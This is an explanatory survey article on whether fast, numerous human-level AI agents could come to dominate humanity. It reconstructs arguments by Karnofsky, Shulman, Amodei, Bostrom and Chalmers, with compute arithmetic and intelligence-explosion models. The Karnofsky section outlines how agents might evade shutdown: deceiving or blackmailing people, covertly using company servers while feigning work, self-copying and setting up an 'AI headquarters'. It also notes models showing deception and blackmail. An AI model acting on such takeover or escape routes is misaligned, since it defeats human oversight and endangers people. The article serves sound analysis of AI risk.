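# Would fast human-level AI agents come to dominate? The arguments and their premises

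## The question, the terms and the five premises

Whether fast AI agents of roughly human ability would come to dominate humanity is an open question in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These agents could do about what a capable person can do at a computer, and no more, but they would work many times faster than people and run in enormous numbers. Much of the literature on AI takeover instead concerns machines far smarter than any person.

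Philosophers have begun to treat this as a separate route to power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish "supercapability", where AI systems gain power because they are far more able than people, from "supernumerosity", where they gain it because copying software is cheap and a large population of capable systems might cooperate. They take the second idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky. They add that people might give power to AI systems that do useful work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, rest the case for existential risk on two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Their account doesn't require superintelligence, because they think millions of human-level AIs in control of much of the economy and of weapons systems could be powerful enough.

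### The terms

A human-level agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can do roughly any task a capable person could do working remotely at a computer. "Human-level" describes the quality of the work, not its speed. An instance, or copy, is one running process of a trained model, and many instances of the same model can run at once.

Training compute is the calculation needed once to create a model, and running compute is the calculation needed each time the model works. A developer who has finished training a model still owns or rents the machines and can use them to run copies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls such a population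 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes them as smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, so they match the agents discussed here in speed and number but exceed them in ability.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second therefore produces about 4,500 words a minute.

An agent is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. This is a weak condition. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would meet it. Every agent could be misaligned in this sense without any of them being dangerous.

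Dominance is a state in which AI agents, not humans, decide important matters and humans cannot reverse this. Takeover is dominance that AI agents gain by deliberately seizing power, though they could also gain it in other ways. Neither term implies extinction or even hardship. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, from a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices at all. Both would be dominance, though Cappelen and colleagues count only the loss of autonomy as an existential risk. If a dictator ruled the world through obedient AI, that would not be dominance, however bad the result, because a human would still be deciding.

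### Three forms of superintelligence

Superintelligence, used alone, usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the debate much of its vocabulary, used the word more broadly, for three forms of intelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

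A human-level agent that runs at fifty times human speed is by definition a speed superintelligence. A large population of such agents may be a collective superintelligence, but size alone doesn't make it one. The definition in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires a system that "vastly outstrips" any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so the agents would have to be organised well enough to meet that standard. Carlsmith (2021) makes the related point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system may outperform the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, and still fall short of the best human organisations using the best available technology.

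It can meet that standard without any quality superintelligence. A million fast copies of a good engineer may finish in a week what takes a human firm years, and by pooling partial results they may reach conclusions that none would have reached alone. But no single copy has a kind of insight that people lack.

Speed and numbers also differ. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Numbers help when a job splits into parts that can be done at the same time, but communication between the parts adds overhead. The guide notes that companies and governments tend to move more slowly than the individuals in them. Bostrom held that each form could eventually produce the others, so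 all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they are good at different things at the start. Anyone who thinks human-level agents matter mainly as a step towards something cleverer relies on that claim.

### Gaining power and losing it

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) shows that humans need not become weak if AI agents become powerful, because "power" covers two different things. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Holding illegitimate power over someone in itself puts that person in a worse position, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains this second kind of power, and so do the patients who recover.

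The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This supports the claim that they would seek power *to* do things, but concluding that they would disempower humans takes a further step. Bales describes two possible steps. Agents might seek power *over* humans as a means, either to use human labour or to keep people from interfering. Or they might harm people's prospects as a side effect, by taking resources that people need or by reshaping the world in ways that suit people less.

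AI systems would have the most reason to control people if their abilities fell within a middle range. Weaker systems could not control anyone, and stronger ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Human-level agents seem the most likely to fall within it. They have no bodies, so they would need people for much physical work, and people could switch off their machines. Both give them a reason to want power over humans, but also give humans bargaining power.

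Disenfranchisement is Bales's term for the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It is the closest to dominance of the kinds of disempowerment he lists. Disenfranchised humans could still live comfortably. In one of his scenarios, humans keep a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy, and humans have no say in most of what happens.

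### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for takeover by fast human-level agents comes down to five premises.

1. Speed and numbers: human-level agents will run much faster than people and in numbers that rival the human workforce.
2. Conversion: speed and numbers turn into a matching advantage in what brings power, such as research, wealth and strategy.
3. Common action: enough of the agents act together, and not as rivals or as tools of different owners.
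4. Motive: the agents try to gain power over humans.
5. Failed resistance: humans, their institutions and the AI on their side do not stop them.

Conclusion: AI agents come to dominate humanity.

The argument starts from the assumption that someone builds human-level agents, and it covers what happens next. It does not cover whether dominance would be bad, which is a separate dispute.

The phrase "the AI on their side" matters in premise 5. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 survey of a similar argument, notes that the fair comparison is between AI systems and humans who have the latest technology, including other AI systems. If every bank and army has its own fast agents, the agents that seek power face opponents equipped with fast AI rather than people working at human pace.

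Premise 3 can hold even if no single agent rules and the agents disagree about some things. Carlsmith observes that no one human or human institution runs the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in it. Competing AI systems could leave humans without a say in the same way if together they controlled most economic and scientific activity. A deliberate seizure of power, though, would probably require some coordination, because a lone agent among millions that obey their owners would be unlikely to succeed.

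### Could and would

Suppose that premises 1, 2 and 5 are true and that the agents would act together. Premise 5 must then mean that humans would be unable to stop the agents if they tried. These assumptions show only that the agents could dominate. A country's army could usually overthrow its government, but in most countries in most years it does not. To show that the agents would dominate, the argument for takeover must also establish that they would have a motive.

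Amodei makes the same distinction between ability and intent. He thinks his "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so", and that the key question is whether it would. He rejects the view that AI systems cannot develop such aims, because models have already shown deception, blackmail and other behavior that nobody intended. He also rejects the view that training inevitably produces power-seeking.

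Premise 4 requires agents to have a motive much stronger than an ordinary interest in resources, though it need not involve catastrophe, since dominance may be mild. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power, and, most strongly, that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

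The scope of an agent's goals also matters. In an example from Bales, a stock-trading system with the goal of advising on one particular trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilisation, but a system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might have a use for it. A motive here means a persistent tendency to choose actions because they bring power over people, which doesn't require consciousness or feeling.

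Agents would need a motive to take over, but not to become dominant in other ways. If people hand over control because agents do the work better and more cheaply, the agents could end up in charge without trying to.

### How to weigh a chain of premises

An argument with five premises can seem convincing at every step and still have a doubtful conclusion. Suppose each premise is 80% likely and independent of the others, so learning that one is true doesn't make the others more or less likely. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a reader who finds every premise probable should still think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

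These premises are not independent, so the probability that all five are true is the probability of premise 1, times the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, times the probability of premise 3 given the first two, and so on. The result can differ greatly from the product of their separate probabilities. If premise 1 is 80% likely and each later premise is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the total is about 52%. Five premises that are each 80% likely on their own can all be true with any probability from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related.

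Some links raise the figure. If speed and numbers give the agents an advantage in research and strategy, they also give them an advantage over anyone who resists. If the agents are copies of one model, they probably share the faults of their training, so a motive in one suggests the same motive in the rest, and they can act together more easily. Other links lower it. Greater numbers may mean more owners with opposed interests. Agents that seek power may also reveal themselves while they are still weak, and Carlsmith expects that alarming failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international bans.

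On balance, the upward links look stronger. A strategic advantage that didn't help against opponents would hardly be an advantage, so conversion and failed resistance are nearly the same claim. Someone who assigns each premise a probability of 80% should therefore put the conclusion somewhat above 33%.

Estimating an outcome's probability by splitting it into stages can make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and arrived at a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the view that AI could destroy humanity, named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it partly by failing to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier stages had already happened, and partly by habitually giving every stage a middling probability, so that a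 long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

Multiplying probabilities can also inflate a risk. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, with no particular reason for the number. Multiplying those chances gives a 63% chance of extinction over the century. But refusing to multiply doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on.

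Carlsmith's own report applies the method. He gave 65% to the claim that powerful planning systems will be feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to aligned versions being much harder to make, and 65% to some of the systems seeking power in high-impact ways, with each estimate after the first assuming that the earlier claims hold. The product is about 13.5%. Two more premises, on human disempowerment and on whether it would be a catastrophe, brought his total to about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. These figures don't apply to the five premises above, because Carlsmith starts with whether anyone builds the systems and considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

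He also treats his product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true. That applies even more strongly here, because the 33%, or 52%, is the chance of only one route to dominance, and other routes add to the total.

Cappelen and colleagues instead multiply the chances that each way of surviving fails. They name four ways: science stalls, humanity bans the research, the systems have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that for someone with no view either way, the relations between these ways of surviving make disaster more probable than it first appears. This method overstates the risk if the list omits a way of surviving. A list of steps to disaster tends to understate the risk because it can omit other routes to disaster.

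### Five positions

Writers disagree about fast human-level agents mostly because they accept different premises. The table gives the typical form of five positions. The second often relies on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

| Position | Accepts | Replaces | Denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and speed would be enough | 1, 2 and 5; assumes 3 for "could" and adds 4 for "would" | None | None |
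| Human-level AI matters because it leads to superintelligence | 1, 4 and 5 | 2, with AI research that produces superintelligence; 3, with the lead of one system or a few | None |
| Humans would hand over control without a fight | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4, with human incentives to delegate; 5, with a failure to resist at all | None |
| Power comes from societies, not from quick minds | 1, at least for argument's sake | None | 2 |
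| AI agents would live under law and trade | 1, and much of 2 | None | 3 and 5; also 4, where trade pays better than force |

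## The view that numbers and speed would be enough

Some writers hold that human-level agents could defeat humanity without becoming smarter than people, because they would be so numerous and work so fast. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes.

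### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AI systems would attack. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building systems with human-like research and planning abilities that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He therefore assumes common action and motive, and argues for the other three premises. The outcome he describes is harsher than dominance, since the AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

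The usual argument at the time was about superintelligent AI with what Bostrom called cognitive superpowers, such as the ability to invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky doesn't reject that argument, but he thinks AI would be dangerous even without superintelligence.

In Karnofsky's version, a developer builds one system that can do anything a person could do working remotely at a computer. Training the system takes far more computation than running it, so the developer can use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies do paid work, and the income buys or rents more hardware. Some also look for ways to run more agents on each machine, and the population could grow to billions. Each copy may have the skills of an unusually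 well-paid person, such as a scientist, software engineer or financial trader, so together they might build an economy at least as big as the human one. Karnofsky concludes that agents with such numbers and resources would threaten civilisation as a whole if they set out to disempower humanity.

Karnofsky supports the last step by imagining a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who want to bring down civilisation on Earth and can act here only through the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and should therefore worry about a large population of AI agents without bodies. The attackers in this comparison are frightening because of their number, their growth and their shared purpose, even without superhuman cleverness.

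The comparison overstates AI agents' advantage in one way and understates it in another. Nobody on Earth could switch off the people on another planet, whereas AI agents run on machines that humans own and power. But people on another planet would have to break into banks, laboratories and armies from outside, while many AI agents would already be working inside them.

In an appendix, Karnofsky discusses how AI agents could avoid being shut down. If people have created a huge population of agents, he expects the agents mostly to behave well and wait, as a population does before a revolution, while their role in the economy grows. They would then need a place to run servers and factories that nobody will shut down, which he calls an "AI headquarters". To get one, they could persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting property for them, exploit security holes to use a company's servers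 for their own ends while appearing to work hard for the company, or strike a deal with a government. From a safe base they could earn money, recruit more allies, develop weapons and break into the computers that control other people's equipment.

If people keep human-level agents scarce instead, Karnofsky thinks a single one could start the process. It could break into servers, copy itself a few times, recruit some human allies and earn money to rent more computing power. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. He quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher he thanks for discussions behind the essay, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". So the argument requires hardware on which a large population could grow, but not a large population at the start.

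Skilled people sometimes succeed at fraud, hacking and recruiting accomplices, so human-level agents plausibly could too. It is harder to believe that a vast number of agents could keep a conspiracy going for months without a leak, a blunder or a defection. Karnofsky assumes away much of that difficulty by starting with agents that coordinate. He calls the appendix speculative and says his main point doesn't depend on any particular route.

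He also argues that because few things could end human civilisation if they tried, anyone about to build one should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely.

Karnofsky went further in an interview published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), saying that one can make "the entire case" for extreme concern on the assumption that AI never becomes smarter than a human. This assumption avoids a long dispute about what intelligence beyond the human level could achieve. Someone who thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because the world is too unpredictable even for a brilliant planner, may still accept that a second population of billions would matter. But Karnofsky was describing AI as capable as the *most* capable humans, which is a higher standard than matching a competent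 remote worker.

In the same interview he described a good outcome that also depends on numbers. Dangerous AI systems would still exist, but safe ones would outnumber them and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals today. A large population of agents is therefore a threat only if most of them are hostile or do nothing to stop the hostile ones.

### The arithmetic of copies

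Karnofsky got "several hundred million" by dividing one number by another. He built his example on the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much calculation advanced AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one instance needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Then:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time for one instance

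A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The computing power used to train the model once could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

The number of copies that could run for a year is proportional to the training compute and inversely proportional to the compute needed to run each copy. The table shows how many could run if either amount of compute is ten times larger or smaller.

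| Operations to train | 10¹³ a second to run | 10¹⁴ a second to run | 10¹⁵ a second to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10³¹ | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 320 million |

A tenfold error in one input can change the estimated population from about the size of the United States to one that rivals the human workforce. But if both inputs grow tenfold, the errors cancel. Larger models tend to take more compute both to train and to run, so the estimate is somewhat more robust than it looks.

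Karnofsky's figures differ from Cotra's central estimates. His figure for running compute is about a tenth of hers, which by itself makes the population ten times larger. His figure for training compute is low, at about the 30th percentile of one of her estimates of the amount needed, because he wanted a scenario in which human-level AI arrives early, around 2036. He writes that her central figures would give an even larger population, but later.

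The calculation gives years of work. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer trained the model for a year, the hardware can run about 300 million copies at once. If training took three months, the hardware must be four times as powerful and can run about 1.3 billion. The copies can keep running as long as someone pays for power and repairs.

Running more copies and running them faster both draw on the same computing power. If 300 million copies could work at human pace, the same hardware could run roughly three million copies at a hundred times human pace. Multiplying the full number of copies by the full speed therefore counts the same chips twice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for rapid AI progress, estimates both numbers for a single computing budget. In that scenario, a leading company uses 6% of its computing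 power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Those copies are superintelligent rather than human-level, and together they do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people.

The training run in the example would also be expensive. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay from 2022, puts the cost of 10³⁰ operations at about $10 trillion in 2021 prices, roughly a tenth of world output that year. It adds that the cost of computing seemed to be halving every two and a half to four years. At that rate, the training run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion by 2036.

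### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky's figure was an illustration for a system nobody had built. The same reasoning gave a much smaller number for a real model. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each writing ten words a second.

More recent estimates start from the chips that companies own or will soon receive. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This figure combines two methods. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first method divides this by the number of tokens in a human working day, which is 240,000 if people think at about 380 words a minute,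 and gives about 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people an hour, and gives 2.4 to 24 million.

They compared this with the older method of dividing computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, OpenAI's hardware would support about 100,000 workers, and at Karnofsky's 10¹⁴, about a million. So estimates for one company in one year range from 100,000 to 80 million, depending on what counts as a person's work.

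By October 2026 the projected numbers were far larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, using forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply. They multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models. Because agents can run day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

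The 2022 illustration and the 2026 projection describe populations of similar size, but Karnofsky gave the whole population to one developer, whereas Li and Bye count chips that will belong to many companies in rival countries. The agents they count are also sessions of existing models. *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Any such count will soon be out of date. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents had grown almost twice as fast as raw computing power. The hardware for a population of this size is coming, and the larger doubts are about how good the agents will be and whose orders they will follow.

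### A formal argument

A philosophical paper from 2024 defends a stronger conclusion than Karnofsky's, namely that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has five premises of its own:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.
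4. If someone builds a misaligned version, some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI with this capability tries, it will succeed.

The conclusion follows logically from these premises.

Much depends on the word "capable". The paper calls an AI system capable of something when it *would* succeed if it tried. The author's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would beat him at chess unless Carlsen chose to lose. In a weaker sense of the word, the system needs only a real chance of succeeding when it tries.

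That definition makes the fifth premise true almost automatically, but it moves the question of whether humans could resist into the first premise. A reader who expects armies, police and loyal AI systems to defeat any attempt should therefore reject the first premise, even if they are certain that human-level AI is coming.

The paper's author holds that many AI systems would be able to disempower humanity if they surpassed people in just some of the fields that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. The argument doesn't require superintelligence, or even AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

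He argues that humans control the planet and all its other mammals because of their superior minds. He also cites advantages specific to software. Signals travel much faster in computers than in nerves, AI systems don't tire, they can communicate almost instantly, and a developer who could train one could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions. He adds that such systems might improve AI, and that people might hand them control of infrastructure and weapons.

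The comparison with other mammals does little to show that merely human-level agents would dominate. People outthink other mammals by a wide margin at almost everything, while these agents would only equal people, so speed and copying would have to make up the difference. A researcher who works a hundred times as fast as any rival may well achieve more than all of them without a better mind, provided the research doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. The paper doesn't argue at length that speed and copying would be enough. In defending the first premise, its author treats it as clear that sufficiently intelligent systems able to multiply and coordinate could disempower humanity, and the objections he answers concern whether anyone can build such systems.

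### What Shulman and Amodei add

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Shulman explained why one instance might be worth many workers. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a full-time job. It can also have far more education than any person and stay focused on its task. Shulman estimated that a single advanced chip running software as efficient as a human mind might do the work of 40 or more people. By his count, factories were already making tens of millions of such chips a year. At 40 workers per chip, ten million chips would equal 400 million workers.

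He is careful not to assume huge improvements in the quality of thought. His agents have human abilities plus some that people lack, such as copying themselves, running faster and training for the equivalent of many lifetimes. He still calls the result wildly superintelligent, which fits Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

Shulman's most distinctive argument concerns how agents on servers could gain physical power. Their scarcest resource at first would be manual labour, so he expects them to direct human workers through smartphones and headsets, which would let people without training do skilled manual work. Those workers would build robots. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and a car weighs about as much as fifteen or twenty people, so Shulman estimates that the same factories could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. Once robots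 build most of the robots, he thinks their number could double within months. After that, human labour would give people little bargaining power.

He cites the conversion of American industry in the Second World War as a precedent, which took several years even with government backing. He expects AI management to make such a conversion much faster, but nobody has tested that. In his account, people build the robot industry because it is profitable, and they could change their minds while building it.

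Shulman is only a partial example of the view that numbers and speed are enough. He told Patel that most of the takeover scenarios that worry him involve AI systems doing AI research and improving themselves. He thinks that process would already be far along when fully human-level AI arrived, so a world with human-level agents and nothing stronger might not last long.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that can use text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. He acknowledges that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow them down.

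He then asks what a national security adviser should think if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027. The country could divide its people among software, cyber operations, physical research, relationship building and statecraft. It could take ten mental actions for every one that other countries took, which is the bottom of his range for speed. He thinks a competent official might call this the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei's country has fewer inhabitants than Karnofsky's distant planet, but they are faster. They are also much cleverer than any person, so his view that they could take over the world only partly supports the case that human-level agents would dominate.

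The agreement among these writers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they didn't reach their views independently. Karnofsky drew on Cotra and thanks Shulman, Shulman refers to Cotra on why AI would attempt a takeover, and the 2024 paper relies on Cotra's projections of computing power.

### Whether anyone could use so many agents

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* argues that hundreds of millions of new workers would probably not be of much use in their first year. If the manager of a trading firm suddenly received a hundred, a thousand or a million extra staff, someone would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and make sure that people did tasks in the right order. Even a thousand office workers are hard to manage, although a million drones watching a city might be fairly easy.

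Research also takes time to produce income. A new product needs physical prototypes, parts, trials, regulatory approval and customers. The critique's author estimates that new drugs take about 10 to 15 years to reach the market and new energy technologies take decades, but expects the first developer to have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years. Rivals would spend that time lobbying against the company or trying to steal the technology. The author also expects governments to pay for much of the work and to want weapons, mines and surveillance before scientific discoveries. If this is right, Karnofsky's loop, in which agents earn money that buys more agents, would run much more slowly than he suggests.

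The best replies to the critique appear in the critique itself. Scientific research may split into modules that need little central management. Companies and governments would have years to adapt as they took on weaker AI systems. More capable agents could also supervise the rest, so the developer wouldn't have to find a million human managers. This last reply seems the strongest, since a human-level agent can by definition do remote work, which includes managing people by email and video call.

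Agents that wanted power would also avoid some of the delays. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, but a stolen password or a successful bribe works immediately. Weapons and robots would still need factories, so the objection holds for any plan that depends on physical production.

Supervisors don't eliminate the work of coordination, either. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes this as a parameter missing from models of an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky also leaves it out when he counts 300 million copies as doing 300 million times the work of one.

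The critique still accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but it doesn't treat the huge numbers as critical to that conclusion. The agents might share a design and so find it easy to coordinate. A government afraid of foreign attack might also house them in a fortified site with its own power supply, which could later serve as the headquarters that Karnofsky describes. Karnofsky's own scenario of a single escaped agent also suggests that huge numbers aren't critical. If so, what the agents have access to may matter more than how many there are. For example, a few thousand in charge of a country's military networks could be more dangerous than a hundred million answering customers' questions.

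## The view that human-level AI matters because it leads to superintelligence

Fast agents may also have access to AI research. A second group of writers thinks this matters more than anything the agents could do with banks, servers or factories. They fear human-level agents mainly because the agents could build something far cleverer than themselves, and they expect that successor to dominate. On this view the agents only have to be good at AI research, which their owners are eager to assign them, and don't have to outnumber anyone or keep a conspiracy secret.

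### Good and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in 1965, in a passage that Thorstad (2022) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

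Good began with a machine that already outdoes everyone. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a version that begins at the human level. He wrote AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
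3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can keep improving. The third premise relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations.

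Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion, which produces better designers, from a speed explosion, which produces faster ones. Suppose that designers double the speed of processors every two years, and that human-level AI running on those processors takes over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and any number of doublings fits within four years. The designers end up thinking enormously faster than people, but no better. Either explosion could happen without the other, though Chalmers thought they would combine well.

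A weak point of the speed explosion is that someone who designs a chip in an afternoon must still wait for a factory to make it. Better software can run on machines the developer already owns, so recent versions of the argument focus on software.

### Bostrom's condition about speed

Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of his book, sets out his answer as a fraction:

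rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money. He expected it to rise faster after what he called the crossover, when most of the improvement comes from the system's own work.

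The guide shows how far an ordinary useful product is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A company reaches the crossover only when its product does most of the company's work.

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide's author isn't persuaded, and the weakest claim in the reconstruction is that progress before the crossover will be quick enough to reach it. One of Bostrom's examples is also out of date. He suggested that a new human-level system might rapidly become more capable by reading the whole internet, but today's models have already learned from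 much of that text.

In Bostrom's argument, whether a project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any rival has started, so even a small lead could be enough for world domination. If it takes many years, several projects can go through it at the same time, and none will necessarily pull far ahead. A takeoff of some months could produce either outcome. A single system with a large enough lead would need no allies, so the argument doesn't depend on millions of agents acting together. The system would still need a motive to take over, because one that obeyed its owners would leave humans in charge.

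### A model of the feedback loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much fast human-level agents would speed up software progress if they did AI research. They start from a system that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900, but they expect software progress to speed up only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and share the same computers for experiments.

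What happens next depends on *r*, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put in so far doubles. A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies on the same hardware.

Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. But the easy ideas run out, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, and a workforce twice the size finishes it sooner. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much work, and the doubled workforce needs longer. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at a steady rate.

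The formula is:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* measures how much more parallel labour speeds up progress. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.23 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table continues from there, keeping *r* fixed for simplicity.

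| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 0.90 times | 1.23 times |
| First doubling | 11 days | 11 days |
| Eleventh doubling | 4 days | 91 days |
| Time taken by the first ten doublings | 75 days | 346 days |

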